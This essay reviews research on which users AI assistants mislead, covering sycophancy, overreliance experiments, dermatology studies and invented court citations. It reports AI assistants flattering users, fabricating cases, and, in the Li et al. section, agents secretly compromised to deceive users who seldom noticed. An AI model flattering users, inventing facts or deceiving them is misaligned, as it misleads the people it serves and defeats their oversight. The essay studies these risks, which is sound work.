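# Which Users Are Most Exposed to Being Misled by AI Assistants

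## What counts as being misled by an AI assistant, and how is it measured?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce fluent text. People consult assistants about symptoms, contracts, computer code and quarrels with their partners. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and most messages were requests for information or practical guidance, according to 2025 figures cited by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

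AI assistants often give good answers, but some are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads just like a right one. An assistant may invent a court case, or give a figure to two decimal places with no basis for that precision. It may also sacrifice accuracy to agree with a mistaken user or flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Some users accept such answers and others reject them. Two groups are often described as likely to be misled: people who know little or are in distress, and experienced people who trust their own judgement. Which group fares worse depends largely on how "worse" is defined.

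### What the harm consists of

Epistemic harm is damage to a person's beliefs or judgement. The most obvious form is a false belief. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, not realising that a language model had made them up.

Users can become overconfident even when no single statement is false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports theoretical and empirical results on assistants that tailor information to the user's hypothesis. Users became more confident in the hypothesis but got no closer to the truth. Users can also lose the habit of checking. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a recurring pattern, especially among novices, in which instant, fluent answers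 remove the sense of difficulty that normally makes people stop and check. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists this weakening of reasoning skills among the risks of AI agents, along with misinformation and personalised answers that keep users from encountering unfamiliar views.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and treats the skipped evaluation itself as the core harm, whatever the quality of the output. This view has some merit, but it is too broad to define being misled. It would be odd to say that someone who accepts a correct train time without checking it has been misled. A comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues draw with calculators suggests a more usable standard. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are not yet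 reliable across everything people ask of them, so a user who has stopped checking is open to the next error. For comparing groups of users, lost checking therefore matters mainly because it lets errors through.

Most research concentrates on two simpler events. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its answer when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. A user may distrust an assistant and still copy its answer because a deadline is close. One common explanation of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice with too little checking. Under-reliance matters too, because a user who rejects every answer avoids overreliance but gets no help from the assistant.

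### The two rival claims

The more familiar claim is that naive users fare worst. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) argues that sycophancy is particularly damaging to novices, who struggle to ask good questions, pick out the useful part of a reply and check it. But because the study concentrates on novices, it doesn't show whether experts would have done better. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review earlier work and find that novices tend to over-rely on AI advice and experts to under-rely on it. In that work, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice.

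Distressed users may be exposed for a similar reason. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people fall back on a model's output when a task demands more thought than they can give it. Someone who is grieving or having a psychotic episode may be able to give very little. They may also want comfort more than accuracy, and a sycophantic assistant readily provides comfort.

The rival claim is that experienced people are in more danger because they believe they would notice an error. A tax lawyer with twenty years' experience expects to spot any mistake about tax law, so she reads quickly and misses a plausible one. The invented citations are an example, and Ibrahim and colleagues take them as evidence that even skilled professionals over-rely on plausible output, especially when they are short of time. The example shows that this happens to professionals, but not that it happens to them more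 than to anyone else.

The rival claim also has a difficulty, because people who feel more capable are less willing to defer to outside advice, according to the research that Wolczynski and colleagues review. That reluctance should protect them from bad advice as well as deprive them of good advice. The claim is most plausible in cases that are hard to measure, where the assistant doesn't contradict the expert because its wrong answer matches something she already half believed or concerns a detail on which she had no view.

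### Four traits behind two labels

"Naive" and "experienced" each combine several traits. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the question. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail. Confidence in one's own judgement is a belief about oneself, and it may be inaccurate. Emotional vulnerability is acute distress, mental illness, isolation or a life crisis that may weaken judgement. A cardiologist going through a divorce can be an expert on hearts, a beginner with chatbots, and emotionally vulnerable about her marriage at the same time.

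Researchers do not always distinguish how much people know from how much they say they know. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, "experts" are people who rate their own financial expertise highly, and the paper makes clear that the word implies no credentials. Similarly, some researchers test AI literacy, while others ask people to rate their own. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that had done both with the same participants and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.156. The exact figure deserves little weight, because all three studies come from one research programme and the largest reports a correlation and a significance value that are inconsistent with each other. Still, the result gives no reason to treat self-ratings as a substitute for tests.

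Some of the traits can also be associated with more accurate answers and others with less accurate ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 people six factual questions alongside a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong, and let them search the web. On the questions the chatbot got wrong, each standard deviation of self-rated chatbot literacy was associated with about 50% higher odds of a correct final answer, and confidence was associated with a gain of nearly the same size. Each standard deviation of familiarity with the topic, or of general trust in chatbots, was associated with odds roughly a third lower.

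People who felt familiar with the subject were more likely to accept a mistake about it, while people who felt familiar with chatbots were less likely to. This is one study with six questions, and participants rated all of these traits themselves. They rated their confidence after answering, so someone who had looked up the right answer would naturally be both correct and confident. Still, the result shows that sorting people only into "naive" and "experienced" may average away the effects a study is meant to detect.

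A further trait, need for cognition, applies across all four. It is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and both novices and experts can score high or low on it. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high were the best at resisting an advisor's persuasion.

### Meeting an error and accepting it

A false answer can't harm someone who never receives it, and Jones and colleagues note that an unreliable system can cause harm only to the extent that it persuades people. Susceptibility is the chance that a user accepts misleading output when they encounter it. Exposure is that chance multiplied by how often the user encounters such output.

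The share of wrong answers a person accepts and the number of false beliefs they end up with can rank people differently. Suppose a consultant who uses an assistant all day gets forty wrong answers a month and accepts one in ten, while her father gets four and accepts half. He is five times as susceptible, but she ends the month with four false beliefs to his two. Heavy use and hard questions both expose a person to more errors, and neither implies that the person is naive.

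Almost every experiment measures susceptibility rather than exposure, because the researcher decides how many errors each participant sees. Estimating exposure also requires data from outside these experiments on what people ask in ordinary life and how often the answers are wrong.

### Planted errors

In a planted-error experiment, researchers give people advice that they know to be wrong. The usual design has three steps. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Since the researcher knows the truth, every trial in which the participant and the AI start out on opposite sides of it falls into one of four boxes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out as follows:

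- The user is right, the AI is wrong, and the user holds firm (correct self-reliance).
- The user is right, the AI is wrong, and the user switches (over-reliance).
- The user is wrong, the AI is right, and the user switches (correct AI reliance).
- The user is wrong, the AI is right, and the user holds firm (incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance).

Two rates summarise the boxes. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that users keep after receiving wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that users correct after receiving correct advice. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

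*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used these two rates and ten followed an older convention. The older convention counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, even if the participant had given the same wrong answer before receiving the advice. Ignorance and gullibility therefore both raise the overreliance score, which matters a great deal when comparing novices with experts.

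Overall accuracy is an even cruder measure. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a person working with an AI can improve either by telling good advice from bad or by following more of it. In their experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants could see when the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications. They followed its advice more often when the two agreed, whether it was right or wrong, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. If the AI is mostly right, following it indiscriminately looks like an improvement.

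Planting errors in an assistant's answers lets researchers show cause and effect. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss reasoning questions with a language model that had been instructed to argue for a given answer. Without feedback on which answers were correct, participants were persuaded in 48% of conversations by a model that was always wrong and in 38% by one that was always right. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%, respectively. Because participants were randomly assigned to conditions, these differences can be attributed to the feedback. Wolczynski and colleagues observe that doctors and financial advisers often find out late, or never, whether advice was right, so the condition without feedback may be closer to much professional work.

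The weaknesses are mostly in the choice of participants and tasks. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or paid online workers, so there is little direct evidence about experts. The chatbot errors that participants see are also unusual. Yazan and colleagues planned to take all their questions from a public collection that chatbots had answered badly, but current models answered most of them correctly, so they had to write five of the six themselves. They also designed their chatbot to be wrong half the time, which helps in studying how people react to errors but not in estimating how often errors occur.

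Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the three-step design fits chatbots badly because people go back and forth with them, accept some parts of a reply and ignore others, and often ask questions that have no correct answer.

For the dispute between the two claims, I think the most serious gap is a different one, and it is

 easy to overlook. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* notes, nobody can infer reliance from a trial in which the user and the AI agreed from the start. Yet an expert whose own mistake the assistant confirms is exactly the person the rival claim is about. She never switches, so she never shows up in the count.

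### Confidence set against accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. To measure it, researchers only need to ask people how confident they are in each answer. In a preliminary test that Jones and colleagues ran with 90 students, average confidence was 64.3% and average accuracy was 47%, on two-option questions where guessing would give 50%. The researchers wanted to write questions that people get wrong, so the gap can't be generalized to students overall. The test also didn't involve AI. A comparison group matters because a gap between confidence and accuracy shows that people are overconfident but not why.

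*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured two things that "calibration" can refer to, in 704 people, some with an AI assistant and some without. The first was how well people predicted their score on a final test. People without AI beat their predictions by 0.93 points on average and people with a plain AI assistant by 0.53 points, but the differences among the study's five groups were small enough to be chance. The second was whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. The group without AI averaged 0.75 and the group with plain AI 0.70, again with no reliable difference between groups.

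A user can predict their total score exactly without knowing which of their answers are wrong. Knowing which answers are wrong is more useful for resisting an assistant's errors, because the user then knows when to check. The measure of this knowledge is undefined for anyone who gets every answer right or every answer wrong. That excluded 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI, and it might exclude most participants in a study of experts on easy material.

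### Conversation records and clinical reports

Experiments cannot ethically take people in crisis and feed them falsehoods. Evidence about them comes largely from records of what has already happened.

One method is to have software, usually another language model, read large numbers of real conversations and label each for signs of trouble. This captures ordinary use, with the user's own problems and the assistant's own errors, and it can show how often those signs appear. It captures the effect on the user less well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1.5 million Claude conversations, mainly reports the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone went on to believe or do. The labels also depend on what people type. A man who writes that he has not slept for four days gives the software a sign of vulnerability to label, but if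 an engineer accepts a wrong load figure without comment, the transcript looks the same as one from a satisfied user.

Counts of reported incidents have a related weakness, because they include only the failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for signs of overreliance.

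A clinical case report is a doctor's detailed account of one patient or a handful. It is useful for studying the delusional spiral, a long exchange in which the user and assistant reinforce each other's increasingly false claims. A good report can establish that such spirals happen and in what order events occurred, including what the patient believed before the conversations began and whether they had already stopped sleeping or taking medication. It cannot give a rate, because nobody has counted the people who had similar conversations and stayed well. It is also hard to tell from a case report whether the assistant helped to make someone ill or the illness drew them to the assistant.

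Conversation records and case reports are best at finding people in visible distress, while experiments mostly find mild errors among healthy volunteers. All of these methods can miss a professional who is calm and confident but wrong.

### The arithmetic of taking advice

Where questions do have correct answers, a short formula shows how the pieces fit:

accuracy with AI = a·c + (1 − a)·w

A user's overall accuracy is ac + (1 − a)w, where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the user's accuracy when the AI is right, and w is the user's accuracy when the AI is wrong. Underreliance lowers c, and overreliance lowers w.

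*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer, for 736 decisions in all. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The terms of the formula can be calculated from the paper's counts. The AI was right in 644 decisions, so a is 87.5%. The physicians finished with the right answer in 577 of those, so c is 89.6%. The AI was wrong in the other 92 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in only 31 of them, so w is 33.7%. The formula gives a final accuracy of 0.875 × 0.896 + 0.125 × 0.337 = 0.826.

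When the AI was wrong, the physicians' final answers were right in 31 of 92 decisions, which gives a w of 33.7%. They had been right in only 48 before seeing its advice, so 44 of their 61 wrong final answers were already wrong, and the other 17 were right answers that they gave up. Questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. The fair measure of the damage is therefore the fall from 48 to 31, about 18 percentage points. On the questions where the AI was right, the physicians gained about 16 points. They lost more per wrong suggestion than they gained per right one, but their overall accuracy still rose considerably because right suggestions were seven times as common.

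How an expert compares with a novice depends on the same distinction. In an invented example, each receives 100 wrong suggestions. The expert would have answered 90 of the questions correctly alone and gives up 27 of those answers. The novice would have answered 50 correctly and gives up 20. Neither turns a wrong answer into a right one after wrong advice.

| Out of 100 wrong suggestions | Expert | Novice |
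|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 90 | 50 |
| Right answers given up | 27 | 20 |
| Share of right answers given up | 30% | 40% |
| Right after the advice | 63 | 30 |
| Wrong after the advice | 37 | 70 |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 27 | 20 |

The novice gives up a larger share of right answers, 40% against the expert's 30%. Yet the expert loses more accuracy, 27 points against 20, because she had more right answers to lose. The novice looks far worse under the older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe, with 70 cases of overreliance to the expert's 37, although 50 of the novice's 70 answers were wrong before the AI gave its advice. All three figures are valid. The share of right answers given up measures susceptibility, the fall in accuracy measures the harm from consulting the AI on those questions, and the overreliance count includes every wrong final answer,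 whether or not the AI caused it.

Even the full table doesn't show when wrong advice reinforces a mistake the user had already made. If each question has only two options, the AI's wrong suggestion agrees with every wrong answer the user already had, which is 50 answers for the novice and 10 for the expert. These agreements don't affect any reliance rate because nobody switched answers, but they may leave some users more confident in a falsehood.

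How much these errors matter depends on the AI's accuracy. If it is right nine times in ten, its wrong suggestions lower the expert's overall accuracy by 2.7 points and the novice's by 2. To break even, the expert has to gain 3 points on the questions where the AI is right, and the novice a little over 2. If they start from the same 90% and 50% on those questions, the expert can gain at most 10 points and the novice 50. So a novice who is more likely to accept wrong suggestions could still benefit much more from using the AI.

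## Do people who know the subject catch more of the AI's mistakes?

Knowing a subject can protect users because they can compare the assistant's answer with the one they already know or, if they don't know the answer, may still notice poor reasoning. A dermatologist looking at a photograph of a mole can do both, while her patient can usually tell only whether the explanation reads well.

Research on doctors has not settled how much these protections help. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that some earlier researchers concluded that doctors need medical knowledge to withstand an AI's errors, some found that experience made little difference, and others found that AI misled medical experts too. Xu and colleagues ran their own experiments with 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine*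 published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

### Two tasks of very different difficulty

Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Beforehand, they read a short lesson on the visual signs of melanoma and answered two practice questions. Their AI was an image classifier that the researchers had trained for the purpose. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right on ten of each person's 12 and wrong on two.

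The physicians had a much harder task. They also saw 12 photographs, but had to type in their top three diagnoses, with the help of an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The medical students did this task too.

Participants saw the AI's answer in one of four forms. One group saw only the predicted diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. A second saw a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that contributed to the prediction, and a third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth read a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

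The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to justify that diagnosis in a few bullet points, listing only the criteria it was certain of. They acknowledge that this wording may have made the explanations sound more confident. An assistant that was free to disagree or express doubt might mislead people less, so the results apply best to an assistant that argues firmly for whatever answer it has reached.

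Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the answer and could revise theirs. Others saw the answer from the start, and later reconsidered their diagnosis with the AI's answer hidden.

### What lay users gained and lost

Lay participants were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI's help. This average combines large gains on some photographs with larger losses on others. With a language-model explanation, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, the gains won:

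0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 ≈ 7.6 points

Xu and colleagues report 7.7, and rounding explains the difference. By the same figures, gains and losses break even when the AI's accuracy is about 61%, the value of *a* at which *a* × 13.4 equals (1 − *a*) × 21.1.

| What lay users saw | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Net gain, calculated | Net gain, reported | Break-even AI accuracy |
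|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.2 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.6 | +7.7 | 61% |

The written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, but they hardly changed the break-even point. People who read them followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with a bare prediction, the explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, they raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, though people who receive wrong answers are still worse off than they would be without an explanation.

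The evidence that written explanations have this particular effect is modest. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss is distinguishable from chance on its own. Combined, they widen the gap between right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (p = 0.032). If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time, and the researchers ran a great many tests.

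The 61% figure also depends on the two effects staying the same as the AI's accuracy changes, and they might not. People who could see that the AI was often wrong would probably trust it less, as participants did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues when they learned the correct answers. But a lay person with a photograph of a mole gets no such feedback, and could unknowingly go on using an AI whose accuracy had fallen below break-even.

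Lay users could, however, tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice to some extent. Suppose that they would have been about 70% accurate alone, both on the photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong. Good advice could then have raised their accuracy by about 30 points, and bad advice could have lowered it by about 70. They gained 13.4 points, or 44% of the possible gain, and lost 21.1 points, or 30% of the possible loss. If they had been unable to tell good advice from bad, the two percentages would have been about equal.

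Average accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, so it hides where the AI helped. With the AI, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but by only half a point on melanomas, a change indistinguishable from zero. The AI helped people avoid some false alarms, but there is no sign that it helped them find more cancers.

Lay users also had trouble judging the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay users still gained about 9 points more from a written explanation than from similar photographs, and about 11 points more than from a heatmap. In one case the classifier mistook an atypical mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, colour and border in support. The mole did look abnormal, so a reader would have needed to know that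 a benign mole can look like that to catch the mistake.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how this might lead to patients arriving convinced of the AI's diagnosis, so that doctors have to talk them out of it as well as find the right one. This is plausible, but the experiment did not observe any clinic visits.

### Did the physicians resist the errors?

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by an estimated zero to about two points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall". In their account, lay people use the explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to test a belief they already have.

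But the physicians had very few right answers to lose, because without the AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they had given up 30% of their right answers, as the lay users who read written explanations did, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 percentage points.

With so few participants, such a fall would be very hard to detect. Even all 153 physicians together saw only about 380 wrong suggestions. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with about 44 right answers on those cases. Giving up 30% of these would mean losing 13 answers, or about three for each of the four forms of advice. The two groups' tasks also differed so much that Xu and colleagues call the two studies "not directly comparable".

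Accuracy is also a poor measure of resistance on this task because a physician can replace her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, and her score stays the same. Nearly nine in ten of the physicians' unaided first diagnoses were wrong, so most of the bad advice they took would not lower their accuracy. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two options, because a lay person who switches to the AI's wrong answer must have been right before, so the switch lowers the score. A better test would count how often physicians changed their diagnosis to match the AI's wrong one.

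The physicians also seem to have resisted good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and their top three included the right diagnosis about 60% of the time. The AI was right about 79% of the time, so a physician who simply copied it would have more than doubled her score for first diagnoses. This fits the under-reliance among experts that Wolczynski and colleagues describe. The physicians may therefore have avoided some of the AI's errors because they were generally reluctant to follow it, not because they recognised the errors.

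Physicians who start with more right answers still give some of them up. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up about 35% of their right answers after wrong advice, close to the 30% estimated for lay users above. This is evidence that physicians aren't generally immune to wrong advice, but it doesn't show that they are as susceptible as lay people, because the studies used different questions.

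The best evidence for the idea that expertise protects people from AI mistakes concerns confidence. Among physicians who read written explanations, confidence tracked accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. For lay users, written explanations weakened the match between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. This suggests that physicians got something from the explanations that lay people could not. But only a few dozen physicians read them, so the correlation is imprecise.

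The physicians were no more accurate with written explanations than with a prediction alone. In the preprint, their first diagnoses improved by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a gap small enough to be chance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in the published study did best with no explanation.

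### What the medical students add

The medical students are a fairer comparison for the physicians because both groups diagnosed the same conditions under the same rules. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They classed people as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). It was also 7.3 points lower among people with more knowledge of skin disease.

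These results are in the direction the firewall idea predicts, but the label "deferential" is misleading. It covers anyone who missed every case the AI got wrong, including people who ignored the AI and simply didn't know the diagnosis. Each physician or student saw two or three such cases. Someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each one right would miss them all between 69% and 78% of the time without looking at the AI's answer. On the lay task, where people were right about 70% of the time, someone who ignored the AI would miss both cases only 9% of the time.

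So if the students knew less than the physicians, more of them would count as deferential even if they were no more willing to follow the AI. The result still matters to patients, because a larger share of physicians than students reached at least one right diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but it doesn't show that the physicians were better at spotting a bad suggestion.

Orson Xu, the study's lead author, makes a broader claim that depends on the same label. Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. Deferential lay participants were indeed less accurate than the others before they saw the AI's answers (65.8% against 72.5%).

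However, the way the researchers sorted people could produce this gap by itself. By definition, deferential participants got neither of the AI's two wrong cases right, and everyone else got at least one right. If nobody had changed their answers on those two photographs and both groups had done equally well on the other ten, the deferential group would still have scored lower by at least one photograph in 12, or 8.3 points, which is more than the 6.7 points observed. A proper test would need to measure skill on one set of photographs and deference on another.

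People who know the subject may still well catch more of the AI's mistakes. A person with less knowledge has fewer grounds for rejecting a wrong answer, and the lay users' losses show how much harm that can do. But these experiments cannot separate knowing the answer from being able to defend it against an AI.

### Does it help to judge first?

A person who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, meaning that their own judgement shifts towards it. Answering the question themselves first should prevent this, because they then have their own answer to compare with the AI's. This should help an expert more than a novice, whose own answer may be little better than a guess.

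Xu and colleagues found no clear difference in final accuracy between people who judged first and people who saw the AI first. The estimated gap was half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and either could easily be chance. They argue for judging first because the share of deferential people was 8.4 points higher on average among lay users who saw the AI first. That increase was not statistically significant for any form of explanation after adjustment for other differences between participants.

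The largest increase, 19 points, occurred among physicians who read written explanations. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, about 19 in each, so 19% of a group is fewer than four people. Xu and colleagues call their findings "clear evidence" for having clinicians judge first, which is much too strong. HospiMedica, reporting on the published version, says only that such designs may reduce overreliance.

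It is still reasonable for physicians to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. Doing so did not measurably reduce final accuracy, and a physician who has written down her diagnosis can at least see when the AI has changed her mind.

### Technical professionals and a deceptive agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, report a result that seems to contradict the idea that expertise protects people. They recruited 303 people to work with AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks using tools such as file readers and email. The researchers had secretly compromised every agent so that it deceived its user. Each participant did three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and assessing computer code. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "yes" or "unsure" as noticing.

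Very few people noticed. Technical professionals noticed less often than everyone else under all three kinds of warning that Li and colleagues tried, a result they call the "expert's paradox".

| Warning | Technical professionals who noticed | Other participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) |
| A reminder with every reply | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) |
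| An alert that interrupted the task | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) |

The gaps are small, and Li and colleagues report no significance test for them, but their percentages allow an approximate one. The percentages match whole numbers of detections if each person's three tasks count separately, which gives the professionals 44 detections in 357 tasks and the others 84 in 552. If expertise made no difference, the professionals would have had about 51 detections, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance roughly one time in six (p ≈ 0.17, from a standard test that compares the two groups within each type of warning). Even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats three answers from the same person as if they came from three people.

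Li and colleagues also report inconsistent group sizes. They say they randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 participants to the three warnings, but the groups in the table add up to 183, 60 and 60. Until someone explains the mismatch, comparisons based on these groups deserve caution.

Most of the tasks also fell outside the professionals' expertise. Li and colleagues define professionals as people with advanced IT or coding skills, which give no special knowledge of job applications or medical reports. Only the two coding tasks tested them on their own subject. On one, none of the professionals noticed the deception, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. On the second, 9.1% of the professionals and 13.5% of the others noticed it. These are the most relevant comparisons in the study, but 8.1% and 13.5% would be three and five people out of 37, so each gap probably depends on a handful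 of people.

In a separate result with stronger statistical support (p = 0.0028), people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed the deception in 4.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence of the expert's paradox, although an advanced degree in one subject, such as history, does not make someone an expert in another, such as code. People aged 35 and over also noticed the deception less often than younger people. The researchers tested each trait separately, so the effect of education may partly be an effect of age.

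Noticing something odd is also a loose measure of catching a deception. Every agent in the study was compromised, so a participant who was suspicious of all software would count as having detected something. With only the opening notice, 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd, and 2.7% could correctly describe what had gone wrong.

Li and colleagues explain the paradox by saying that professionals check the quality of an agent's output but assume the agent is working as it should. A programmer might closely read the code an agent wrote without asking why the agent wrote it that way. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that subject knowledge protects people only against errors they think to look for. But the researchers base it mainly on participants' comments, which cannot show that expertise caused the oversight. In these results, technical expertise gave no visible protection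 against a deceptive agent, and it is unclear whether it made people worse at noticing one.

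## What misleads experienced professionals?

A radiologist who can find tumours on her own may look less carefully at a scan that software has already marked. A lawyer may not check a case that an assistant cites, even though looking it up would take two minutes. An assistant can also persuade a professional to drop a sound objection that a beginner might never have raised.

### Plausible errors in medical advice

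*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors accept errors in advice they are free to ignore. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference works. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

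Three doctors who did not know which group a physician was in then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. *Trust or Verify?* (2025) had its aim and analysis plan written down in advance, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked out a striking result afterwards.

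These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the physicians' work on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. The gap may therefore have been larger than 28 points among those who read a flawed recommendation.

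But the gap also overstates how far the errors misled them, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. Suppose a doctor gets a certain kind of case right 75% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a correct recommendation. If she completely ignores a wrong recommendation, she will still score 15 points below the comparison group. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice. Chanda and colleagues did record unaided answers, and found that scores fell by about 18 points on the questions their AI got wrong.

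The trial had no novice group, so it shows that experts are at risk, but not that they are at greater risk than other people. In one comparison of radiologists, inexperienced readers lost more accuracy than very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced ones.

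Qazi and colleagues also did not include physicians without AI training, so the 20 hours of training may have helped considerably but not enough. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of an extra safeguard among 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Invented citations in court

Legal knowledge gives little protection against an invented court case. No lawyer knows every case, and a language model can produce a fictitious one with a believable name, a citation in the right format and quotations that sound like a judge wrote them. A lawyer has to look the case up to tell that it is false.

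The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers at first stood by the citations when their opponents and the court challenged them. They submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had generated those too. In June 2023 the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

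Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who issued an order containing a nonexistent appeal decision, invented passages of legislation and statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft it. In October 2026 an appeal court removed the judge from the case. A state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases.

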